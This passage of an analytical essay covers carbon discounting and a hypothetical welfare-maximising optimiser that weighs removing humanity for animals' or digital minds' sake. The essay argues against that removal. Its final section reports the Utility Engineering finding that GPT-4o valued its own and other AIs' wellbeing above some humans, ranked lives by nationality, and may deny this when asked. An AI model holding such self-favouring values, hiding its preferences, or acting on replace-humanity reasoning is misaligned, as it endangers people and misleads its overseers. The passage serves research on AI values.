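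| Year | Damage in that year | Value today at 2% | Value today at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | $0.78 | $0.78 |
| 100 | $3.49 | $0.48 | $0.18 |
| 200 | $15.48 | $0.29 | $0.04 |
| 300 | $68.62 | $0.18 | $0.01 |
| All 300 years | | $123 | $53 |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% more than halves the social cost of carbon, although each tonne does the same damage. The full DICE model, in which warming and growth change over time, gives $176 per tonne at 2% and $87 at 3%.

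### What the discount rate stands for

Most of these models build up the discount rate from a formula by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g

The first term, ρ, is a pure preference for the present, which gives people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. The second term adjusts for the likelihood that later people will be richer. In it, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1.24, an extra dollar is worth 42% as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

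Rennert and colleagues prefer ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.24, and compare these with 0.8% and 1.57. With growth of about 1.4% a year, the first pair gives a discount rate of roughly 2% and the second roughly 3%. The welfare of someone alive in 200 years counts for 67% as much as that of someone alive now under the first pair, and 20% as much under the second.

Both pairs are meant to fit observed interest rates, so data constrain the choice. But interest rates reflect the return that people alive today will accept for waiting, and the people of 2200 can't take part in these markets. Whether the market should determine how much their losses count is an ethical question. The answer makes a large difference, since *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds that an extra percentage point of pure time preference lowers published estimates by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne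 of carbon dioxide.

EPA and DICE let the discount rate fall over time, partly because future rates are uncertain. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a dollar of damage in 200 years is worth either 13.7 cents or 0.3 cents today. The average is 7 cents, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.3% rather than 2%. Such differences in the rate matter far more over the thousand years that the optimiser on the planet plans for. At a constant 2%, a loss of $130 trillion in a thousand years is worth about $330,000 today.

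The same reasoning about rich and poor could apply to people living at the same time. With η = 1.24, a dollar is worth about 17 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Rennert and colleagues don't weight losses this way in their main estimate, though they say their model would allow it. The question doesn't arise in DICE, which gives everyone in the world the same average consumption. Robbins would have objected that no measurement can establish the figure of 17. His objection also applies to comparisons between people in different centuries, which are part of every estimate of the social cost of carbon.

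### From $66 to more than $1,200

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, arrive at a far higher figure than the other three estimates:

| Estimate | Dollars per tonne | Range | What the range covers | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 66 | 32 to 485 | Constant discount rates from 5% down to 1% | 4.5% at first, then falling |
| Rennert and colleagues | 185 | 44 to 413 | 5% to 95% of 10,000 simulated futures | 2% near-term rate |
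| EPA | 190 | 120 to 340 | Near-term discount rates from 2.5% down to 1.5% | 2% near-term rate |
| Bilal and Känzig | Over 1,200 | 399 to 2,015 | 95% confidence interval | 2% pure time preference |

The first three figures are for emissions in 2020. The $66 from DICE is for a world in which countries continue their present climate policies. Under the policies that are optimal in DICE, the figure is $50, because an extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world.

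Discounting explains most of the gap between DICE and the next two estimates. Rennert and colleagues started from the $44 estimate from the 2016 version of DICE and changed one part at a time. Newer projections and a newer climate model, with discounting at 3%, raised it to $59. Newer damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185, which accounts for 74% of the total increase.

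Assumptions about damages account for much of the rest. The 3.1% loss that DICE assumes at 3 °C consists of 1.6% from a survey of published studies, 1% for climate tipping points, and 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement for effects the studies leave out. When they used a different review of the evidence, with a 9% loss at 3 °C, the social cost of carbon under the best policies rose from $50 to $124.

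Rennert and colleagues instead add up damages in four areas. Deaths from extreme temperatures contribute $90 and agriculture $84, while sea-level rise contributes only $2, partly because they assume coastal regions adapt in the best possible way. The agriculture figure could be anywhere from −$23 to $263, since some crops may benefit from warmth and extra carbon dioxide. EPA averages the results of three damage functions, including one from this model. It concedes that it implicitly values the effects it can't include at zero, so its estimate is probably too low.

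Bilal and Känzig used a different kind of evidence from most earlier studies, which compare countries to see whether a country's output falls when its own weather is unusually warm. Suppose the whole planet is hot one year, and droughts and storms reduce output by 5% everywhere. One country is also a degree warmer than its neighbour and loses another 1%. Comparing the two reveals the 1% loss but not the 5%, because both countries suffered the larger loss.

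To capture the shared loss, Bilal and Känzig looked at years when global temperature strayed from its trend, for instance because of El Niño or a volcanic eruption, and tracked world output over the next ten years. They estimate that a permanent rise of 1 °C reduces world output by more than 20%, compared with 1% to 3% in earlier work. When they put local temperatures into the same model, the social cost of carbon falls to $149.

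Their argument for using global temperature is good, because droughts and storms depend on the oceans as well as on local heat. The size of the effect is less certain. Their shorter dataset covers 173 countries, but it contains only 60 years of global temperature. They also have to assume that a degree of lasting warming does the same kind of harm as a degree of temporary warming, although El Niño has its own effects on rainfall. They report similar results when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions, but extreme weather explains only about half of the effect. Their estimates also imply that the world would be more than 20% richer today if it hadn't warmed since 1960. They say nobody noticed this loss because it built up gradually and was hidden by ordinary economic ups and downs.

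### One history to learn from

Other attempts to estimate damages from past economic data have been fragile. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes how Newell and colleagues tested 800 plausible formulas relating temperature to economic growth. The formulas gave widely different forecasts for the end of the century, and the data did not clearly support an effect on growth.

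In April 2024 a study in *Nature* by three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated that climate damages would reach $38 trillion a year by the middle of the century. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, critics found serious problems with the study just after a network of central banks and financial supervisors had used it to update its scenarios. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that leaving out Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% of output to 23%. Christof Schötz showed that the study had treated neighbouring regions as independent, which made its results look too certain.

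The Potsdam researchers lowered their figure to $32 trillion in a revision announced in the Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). The institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and that the researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025. They said they would submit a new version.

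Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, think the problem isn't limited to individual mistakes. Temperature affects economies differently in different places, and its effect changes as people get richer and adapt. To estimate anything from the available data, a researcher has to assume that some of these differences don't exist. A single war or economic miracle can then sway the result. Curtin and Burgess recommend caution, but they don't deny that emissions do harm or that reducing them can be worthwhile.

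### A price that depends on the government

The US government has changed its estimate of the social cost of carbon several times. Friedman, of *The New York Times*, reports that White House economists under Obama put it at $42 a tonne and that the first Trump administration, which had stopped counting damage outside the United States, lowered it to less than $5. The Biden administration first used $51, and the EPA then raised the figure to $190.

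The second Trump administration has told agencies to leave climate damages out of their calculations unless a law requires otherwise, according to *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* (The Daily Climate). *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that EPA put no monetary value on climate damage when it proposed to repeal limits on power plants' emissions, a repeal it has since completed. On 12 February 2026 the administration also revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten human health. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) calls the finding the bedrock of federal climate policy.

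According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, one reason the administration gives for dropping the measure is that it is too uncertain. Uncertainty is a reason to use a range, but leaving the damages out has the same effect as setting them at zero, which is below the whole range that Rennert and colleagues report. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the government has removed an attribute from the objective.

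### What it costs to simulate the planet

The climate models used in these estimates need very little computing. DICE represents the climate with four stores of carbon and two components of temperature, which it updates in five-year steps. Rennert and colleagues use a similarly simple model called FaIR, which is why they could simulate 10,000 futures.

Simulating the oceans and atmosphere in detail takes far more computing. In 2025 Daniel Klocke and colleagues ran ICON, a model of the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle, on a global grid with points 1.25 kilometres apart. At this scale a model can represent large storm clouds directly, whereas coarser models have to approximate them. Using 20,480 Nvidia superchips, ICON simulated about 146 days in each day of computing. At that rate, a century would take eight months. Running 10,000 futures to 2300 would take the same machine about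 19,000 years, or all the world's AI chips in 2026 about eight years.

Machine-learned emulators are much faster. An emulator learns from past weather, or from a slower model's output, to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours. It simulates longer periods by repeating that step. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, can simulate about 1,500 years a day on one chip, with grid points about 100 kilometres apart. On Klocke's machine, it could run all 10,000 futures in a little over two hours.

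In exchange for this speed, ACE2 shows far less detail than ICON and simulates only the atmosphere, so something else has to supply the sea temperature. Nobody has observed the weather of a world 4 °C warmer, so an emulator can learn about it only from simulations and will reproduce their mistakes.

### Weather and climate

Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in three weeks, so a simulation for the year 2300 may seem pointless. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist who helped to found chaos theory, explained in the 1960s that small errors in the starting data grow until a daily forecast is no better than a guess, and that errors at small scales grow fastest. Suppose that observing large weather systems allows an 8-day forecast, observing individual storms adds 4 days, and each finer level of detail adds half as many days as the one before. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never exceeds 16 days,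 however good the instruments and computers are.

Researchers usually put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks, though it may be longer. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind. They did this by adjusting the starting data using the weather that followed, which a forecaster wouldn't have yet.

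A climate forecast gives averages and frequencies, such as how many days a year Delhi will be hotter than 45 °C in the 2080s. These depend mainly on how much energy the planet receives and loses. In DICE, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre, and each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by 0.764 °C, which gives 3.0 °C in all. This calculation doesn't use daily weather. Two detailed simulations that start a millionth of a degree apart will produce different weather within weeks, but nearly the same average temperature for the 2080s.

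Climate forecasts have limits. The IPCC's likely range for the warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO2 is 2.5 to 4 °C. Forecasts of local rainfall are less certain, and ice sheets or ocean currents could change abruptly. Human welfare in 2300 is even harder to forecast, because nothing constrains income or population the way the flow of energy constrains temperature.

### What more computing would settle

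How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Russell's controller would avoid 42 billion tonnes of emissions a year by removing people. This would prevent about $8 trillion of damage at EPA's $190 a tonne, or about $50 trillion at Bilal and Känzig's $1,200. But the world would lose its entire output of $130 trillion a year. An objective that included people's welfare, even if measured only by their income, would rule the plan out on any of the four estimates. Most of the benefit is also imaginary, because it consists of preventing damage to people who would no longer exist.

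Ordinary policies are closer to the point where costs equal benefits. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of $80 for each tonne of emissions that US climate policies avoid. This is more than the $66 estimate from DICE but less than the other three estimates, so a government deciding on such a policy needs to know which estimate is right.

More computing could help with the climate step. Finer simulations would show more clearly how clouds respond to warming, a main reason models disagree, and would improve forecasts of local heat, drought and storms. Bilal and Känzig find that varying the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide by a factor of two changes their estimate of the social cost of carbon from $600 to $2,400, a range that better simulation could narrow. But their main estimate is about eight times the $149 they get from local temperatures, and that difference comes from economic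 evidence.

A faster computer can test many more formulas on the same 60 years of data, but it can't extend the record. Researchers will get some of the missing data as the planet warms, and they could collect more now by recording harm in places with poor statistics. They will still be partly guessing how future people will adapt to heat that nobody has lived through.

How much a death should count is an ethical choice that neither data nor computing can determine. *The mortality cost of carbon* estimates that about 4,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 will cause one extra death by the end of the century. Adding such deaths to the social cost of carbon requires a dollar value for each. Before discounting, a value of $1 million adds about $230 to the cost of a tonne, and a value of $10 million adds about $2,300. How much weight to give later generations and how much a dollar is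 worth to the poor are also ethical choices. So is the decision to count only human beings. None of the four estimates includes the welfare of wild animals.

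## A maximiser of total welfare and the unknown sign of humanity's effects

If an optimiser's objective counted every sentient being, including the wild animals that climate economists leave out, people would have terminal value. They still might not survive, because the optimiser would compare their welfare with the welfare it could produce by using their resources differently.

### Replacing people with happier beings

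In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that can rearrange the universe in any way physics allows but can't do its own moral reasoning. If people asked it for as much welfare as possible, it might kill them all and turn their bodies into something capable of more welfare. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, so it would be a coincidence if they were also the best way to turn matter into welfare.

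Suppose each of a planet's 8 billion people has a welfare of 1 per year and uses 2,000 watts, counting everything that keeps their society running. Suppose also that a digital mind with the same welfare needs 20 watts. The power those people use could then support 800 billion digital minds, so replacing the people would raise total welfare a hundredfold.

This argument depends on adding up welfare across all possible beings, including those that will exist only if the optimiser creates them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take this "total view" for much of their analysis in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. On this view, an extra being with a good life counts as a gain, so creating one good life can make up for ending another. An optimiser that maximised average welfare would gain nothing from the swap in the example unless the new minds were happier than people. The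 argument also assumes that digital minds can feel. If they can't, the swap would destroy all the welfare the optimiser was trying to increase.

Many people think that how well existing people live matters, but that nobody loses out if a happy being never comes into existence. An optimiser that counted only existing people would treat killing them as a pure loss. This would protect existing people but not humanity, since the optimiser would not count it as a loss if everyone stopped having children. Giving existing people extra weight has a similar result. Each person uses as much power as 100 digital minds, so an optimiser that gave existing people more than 100 times the weight of anyone else would let them live out their lives, then replace them with digital minds instead of children.

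A right not to be killed rules out killing someone, however much welfare that would produce. An optimiser that respected this right would not simply be maximising total welfare. Its designers would also have to decide how much risk of death the right allows, since almost any large project has some chance of killing someone.

Baum and Owe propose a compromise in which the optimiser leaves the Earth and its surroundings to existing life and uses the rest of the universe to produce as much value as it can. Even if it gave up the whole Milky Way, it would lose only one of about 20 billion galaxies within reach. They find the case for the compromise strong but not definitive. A pure maximiser of total welfare would reject it, because its objective is linear in resources and a galaxy full of happy minds is worth far more to it than one inhabited planet. The compromise would appeal only to an agent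 that gives some weight to preserving what exists.

### What people do to other animals

If the optimiser can't create new kinds of being, and can only keep humanity or remove it, it has to work out whether people raise or lower the welfare of all other animals, and by how much.

Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, starts with insects. There are about 10¹⁸ of them, and he assumes that human activity has reduced their number by 10%. That is about 14 million fewer insects at any time for each of the 7 billion people then alive. The reduction is a benefit if an insect's life contains more suffering than happiness, and a loss if it contains more happiness.

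Tomasik's 10% is deliberately cautious. One index of invertebrate populations fell by 45% in 40 years, and traps in a German nature reserve caught 78% less by weight in 2013 than in 1989. But traps in southern England showed no significant decline between 1970 and 2002. Indices can also exaggerate losses by averaging the percentage declines of different species. If lions fall from 5,000 to 4,500, tigers from 500 to 100, and bears from 50 to 5, the average decline is 60%, but the total number of animals falls by only 17%.

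People also create animals by farming them. Tomasik counted about 24 billion farmed land animals alive at any time, and the number has grown since. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the number of farmed fish at about 13 per person. They report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living.

Tomasik finds that humanity's effects on wild and farmed animals nearly cancel if one counts only mammals and birds. Roughly 500 billion of them live in the wild, so a 10% reduction prevents about 50 billion lives. If a farmed animal suffers twice as much as a wild one, farming adds the equivalent of 48 billion wild lives.

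When he includes insects, the result depends on how he compares species. If he weights animals by number of neurons, farmed birds and livestock suffer as much as about 3 × 10¹⁵ insects, far fewer than the 10¹⁷ that people prevent. If he weights them by body mass, cattle alone are equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁶ insects, and adding the other farmed animals could reverse the result.

### The animals in the soil

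Soil animals far outnumber insects. Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, estimates in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (2025) that there are 4.9 × 10²⁰ nematodes (tiny worms), or about 60 billion for every person. There are also about 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, mostly mites and insect-like springtails. His best guess is that their lives are bad on balance, and that their total negative welfare is 343,000 times as large as humanity's total positive welfare.

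Farming changes the number of these animals. By Grilo's figures, a square metre of cropland contains 1.3 million soil animals, compared with 3.0 million in tropical grassland and 8.9 million in temperate forest. A person in a low-income country uses about 8,700 square metres of farmland. If all of it is cropland that replaced tropical grassland, it contains 15 billion fewer soil animals than the grassland did.

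The table shows the total effect, measured in years of healthy human life, of one such person living for one year. The person's own welfare contributes 0.9. The case where soil animals' lives are good uses Grilo's negative estimate of their welfare with the sign reversed.

| Soil animals | Each counts for 7 millionths of a person | Each counts for 3 billionths | Each counts for 1 trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
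| Not sentient | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Sentient, with bad lives | +71,000 | +31 | +0.9 |
| Sentient, with good lives | −71,000 | −29 | +0.9 |

The first column uses Grilo's weights, the second roughly matches a nematode's share of a human's neurons, and the third is an arbitrary low figure. The table leaves out farmed animals, which matter mainly where the total is 0.9. Tomasik's figures imply about 3.4 farmed animals per person. Grilo estimates that, for chickens, a year on a conventional farm is roughly twice as bad as a healthy year is good. If the same is true of farmed animals in general, the 0.9 becomes negative once a farmed animal counts for more than about an eighth of a person.

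None of the three inputs is well established. On sentience, Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an Open Philanthropy estimate that cows are 80% likely to be conscious. A young nematode has about 240 neurons, and there is much less evidence about whether it feels anything. But a large discount for doubt doesn't remove the problem, because cutting the 71,000 by 99% still leaves 710.

Grilo relied on guesses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google chatbot, for the quality of soil animals' lives. Its guess for the average nematode's welfare was −67% of a fully healthy nematode's. Grilo thinks the true figure could easily be anywhere from −567% to +433%, which leaves a 59% chance that nematodes' lives are bad.

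In the 1990s, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued more generally that suffering probably exceeds happiness in nature, because most species produce far more young than can survive, so most animals die soon after birth. His model contained an error, and the corrected version leaves the question open. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, gives reasons to doubt that anyone could establish that suffering predominates.

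Estimates vary most in how they weigh other species' welfare against human welfare. Grilo fitted two formulas to estimates that the research organisation Rethink Priorities had made for other species. One implies that a nematode counts for about 1/7,000 of a person, the other about 1/1,800,000, and he used a weighted average of the two on a logarithmic scale. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of a future in which humanity settles other planets, total welfare is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A nematode has 240 neurons and a human has 86 billion, so a nematode counts for about 3 billionths of a person under the first rule and about 1/19,000 under the second.

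Even the number of animals is partly assumed. Grilo had no usable nematode counts for each habitat, so he assumed the same ratio of nematodes to mites and springtails everywhere. Studies that count nematodes directly don't consistently find fewer on farmland.

Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, argues that an effect this large shouldn't be ignored just because it may be good or bad. He is right that uncertainty about the sign doesn't make the expected value zero. But an optimiser that followed his figures would let odds of 59 to 41, based on a chatbot's guess, override all its information about people. His figures already lead to odd recommendations. They imply that Veganuary, a campaign to eat vegan food in January, harmed soil animals 3,690 times as much as it helped farmed animals in 2024, because eating less meat frees farmland for wild habitats.

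The +71,000 wouldn't protect people from a powerful optimiser, because it would be an instrumental value and the optimiser could achieve the same effect without people. If soil animals' lives are bad, it could turn farms into desert, which has only about 47,000 soil animals per square metre.

### Lenman's argument

All these estimates concern the present, and later effects could reverse them. Tomasik points out that a larger population would probably lead people to settle space sooner, and thinks this could cause far more suffering than the larger population prevents on Earth.

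The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that the same problem affects even ordinary acts. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, we need to know its consequences for the rest of history, and we know almost none of them. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

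In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains how even a small act can have such effects. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people on their way home. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of your help.

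These effects don't fade over time, because each generation contains more people whose existence depends on the act. Good and bad effects don't reliably cancel either. Suppose the act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. Their sum is typically about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If helping the old lady is worth 1, the later effects make it a mistake in just under half of all cases.

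### When expected value is enough

Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will turn out better, but argues that we don't need to, because we choose by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally probable one in which not helping her does. These unforeseeable effects therefore cancel when we compare expected values, even though they don't cancel in reality. Helping her has the higher expected value because of the benefit to her.

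This reply assumes the "principle of indifference", which says that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects this principle, which can lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you might give red a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because it is one of ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but that people rely on some version of it whenever they bet on a coin or interpret a medical trial. The stories about the old lady match so exactly that any sensible version would apply to them.

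Elinor Mason takes a similar view in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004). She doesn't think we can prove the principle, but thinks we would have to give up practical reasoning without it. Dorsey argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) that Lenman's objection should trouble us no more than general scepticism about the external world does.

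### Reasons on both sides

The principle doesn't help when there are real reasons on both sides. Greaves calls such cases complex cluelessness, and her main example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, and evaluators count that benefit. But the nets also affect population size for generations, because the children may have children of their own, while parents may have fewer once more of their children survive. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

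*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she thinks. But the distinction is useful for thinking about humanity's effect on animals, which is clearly a complex case. The argument that soil animals suffer because most die young is different from any argument that they enjoy being alive, and neither gives an obvious probability.

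One response is to choose a probability anyway and maximise expected welfare. Greaves takes this response seriously, but also explores an alternative in which an agent that can't justify one probability uses a set of them. Suppose the optimiser thinks the chance that soil animals' lives are bad could be from 40% to 70%. With the weights in the first column of the table, the expected effect of one person's year on soil animals ranges from −14,200 to +28,400. Whether keeping humanity is better than removing it then depends on which probability in the set is used.

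The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, an extra benefit of 1 for one of them would settle the choice. Here it only moves the range to between −14,199 and +28,401, which still includes both negative and positive values, so the choice remains open. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing in this situation:

| Rule | When an act is permissible | Result for keeping or removing humanity |
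|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No other act is better on every probability in the set | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | No other act is better on any probability in the set | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | It depends which probability one uses, so there may be no definite answer | It is indeterminate which is permissible |

Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. But she notes that choosing a job or degree has the same structure, and most people make those choices without despair.

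Under the liberal rule, the objective of total welfare would permit an optimiser either to remove humanity or to keep it. The optimiser still has to do something, so its choice would depend on another part of its design, such as a rule against killing or simply the order in which it lists its options.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

An agent that uses a set of probabilities must still know what the possibilities are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we don't know this, because the possibilities we can describe, such as "humanity settles space", are too vague to have a definite value, and there are others that nobody has thought of.

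DiGiovanni groups the unknown possibilities into a catch-all. His method compares two strategies by their expected values under every reasonable way of filling in the vague possibilities and the catch-all. One strategy is better only if its expected value is higher under all of them. He thinks that in almost every pair, neither strategy meets this condition.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown possibilities cancel, as the stories about the dictator do, because discovering one possibility ought to change our beliefs about the rest. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for dangerous ones to take over. This discovery may be a sign that other unwelcome surprises remain. It may also be a one-off, because the possibilities we discover depend on what we read, whom we talk to and what we would like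 to be true. We have no basis for deciding how far to adjust our beliefs about the possibilities we haven't discovered.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises. First, to prefer an act because of its total consequences, we need reason to think that a version of ourselves able to weigh them all would prefer it too. Second, we lack such a reason if we understand the consequences too vaguely. Third, our understanding of any act's consequences, across all of space and time, is too vague.

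One objection is that an agent with incomparable options can end up worse off. It might swap A for B, because it prefers neither, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes an agent must ignore its earlier choices, an assumption he finds less plausible than his own premises. An agent that remembers having held A can refuse the second swap.

*The Train to Arbitraryland* raises a more serious difficulty. People trust their best guesses in ordinary life, even though they overlook possibilities there too, and there is no clear point at which they know so little that they should suspend judgement. DiGiovanni places that point where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This fits the table of soil animals well, since changing one formula or one guess reverses the result, but it is less convincing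 as a reason to suspend judgement about every possible pair of acts. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be hard without being unanswerable, and that claiming nobody could ever form a reasonable judgement is a very strong form of scepticism.

The question is still open. A competition for critiques of cluelessness drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, examined what happens when an agent has further options or can mix them. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, didn't award the special prize of up to $50,000.

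### What more information could settle

Researchers could gather some of the missing information. Burton, an ecologist at the Natural History Museum in London, writes that soil life remains understudied. Counting nematodes on farmland and adjacent wild land would probably show within a few years whether farming reduces their numbers. Experiments could also show whether mites and springtails avoid injury flexibly or only by reflex, which would be evidence about sentience but not proof.

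This research could be very valuable to an optimiser. Suppose the effect of one person's farmland is either +71,000 or −71,000, with a 59% chance that it is positive. If the optimiser keeps the farmland without learning more, it can expect about 12,800. If it first learned the sign and kept the farmland only if the effect was positive, it could expect about 41,900, so almost any research that could reveal the sign would be worth doing.

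But research won't settle all three inputs. If Robbins was right that we can't measure how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, we can't measure how a nematode's compares with a person's either. Scientists can count neurons, but counting them won't establish whether welfare rises with their number, the square root of their number or something else. Someone has to choose a rule, and the sign may depend on that choice. Whether to add up the welfare of possible beings at all is also an ethical question. More information might settle the sign if soil animals turned out not to be sentient, or if every reasonable rule gave the same answer, but neither is guaranteed.

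### What to do in the meantime

A bounded agent can't stop calculating early here, because its ranges haven't separated, but it can still avoid irreversible choices. If the optimiser on the planet spends ten years on research before deciding, it delays the better option by 1% of its thousand years, whereas if it removes humanity and later finds this was a mistake, it may be unable to correct it during the other 99%.

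Brauner and Grosse-Holz think keeping options open is worth less than it seems, because in most of the worst futures indifferent or malicious agents make the later decisions. This is a good reason to worry about who will be in charge, but it applies less to an optimiser that will make the later decision itself, provided its objective doesn't change in the meantime. DiGiovanni suggests that one strategy that might survive his argument is to save resources until we understand more. But waiting also has consequences that nobody has thought of, so it needs some justification beyond expected total welfare.

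That justification can come from other values. DiGiovanni stresses that being clueless about total consequences doesn't undermine honesty or compassion. An agent could also act only on the effects it can evaluate, though it would then no longer be maximising the total. Either way, the deaths of 8 billion people would count heavily against removing them, while the unknown effect on nematodes would count for little or nothing.

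Switching to slower-growing chickens makes the birds' lives better, but they need more feed, and Grilo estimates that the extra cropland affects soil animals 458 times as much as the reform helps chickens. Other improvements probably have small side effects. *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering* suggests better conditions for laboratory animals as a possible example, because they don't appreciably change humanity's effect on the environment.

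## How language models trade off human lives

An agent that added up welfare would have to treat different people's lives as comparable quantities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models already do this. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". "Prefer" here means only that the model picks one description more often than the other.

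### From forced choices to utilities

The researchers put each question several times and in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first. They then turned the proportions into utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. Φ turns the gap between two outcomes' average utilities into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%, in units where the square root equals 1.

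Suppose a model picks a cure for a disease over a new school 84% of the time, and the school over a kayak 69% of the time. The gaps in utility are 1 and 0.5, so the model should pick the cure over the kayak 93% of the time. If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If it usually picks the kayak over the cure, its preferences form a circle and no set of utilities fits them. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a circle, and utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

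Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the networks. While a model processes a description, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the description's utility. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. So the activations contain information about utility, but as with the theorems on world models, the fact that researchers can extract it doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe might instead be picking up how pleasant a description sounds.

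Another test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The researchers had already fitted utilities for the possible answers, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. If a question had ten possible answers, guessing would succeed only 10% of the time, so this is good evidence that the utilities also apply to open questions. But the choices were hypothetical, and the model only had to name an option.

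### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people an outcome saved and where they came from. For each group X, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The slope a describes how much the model responds to the number of people saved, and b is the utility of saving one person. An exchange rate is the number of people from one group whose rescue has the same utility as rescuing one person from another group.

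Under GPT-4o's fitted preferences, one life from Japan was worth roughly ten from the United States, and one atheist life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. In an experiment on years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

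With some invented figures, suppose both countries have a slope of 1, b is 2.3 for Japan, and b is 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person has a utility of 2.3. Saving ten Americans has the same utility, because ln(10) is 2.3. The rate stays at ten to one however many people are involved, but only because the slopes match. If Japan's slope is 0.8 instead, the rate changes with the numbers:

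| Japanese lives | Equivalent US lives, equal slopes | Equivalent US lives, slopes of 0.8 and 1 | US lives per Japanese life, slopes of 0.8 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 630,000 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the model puts American lives first. A single figure for how much it values a nationality is therefore meaningless without the number of lives used to calculate it.

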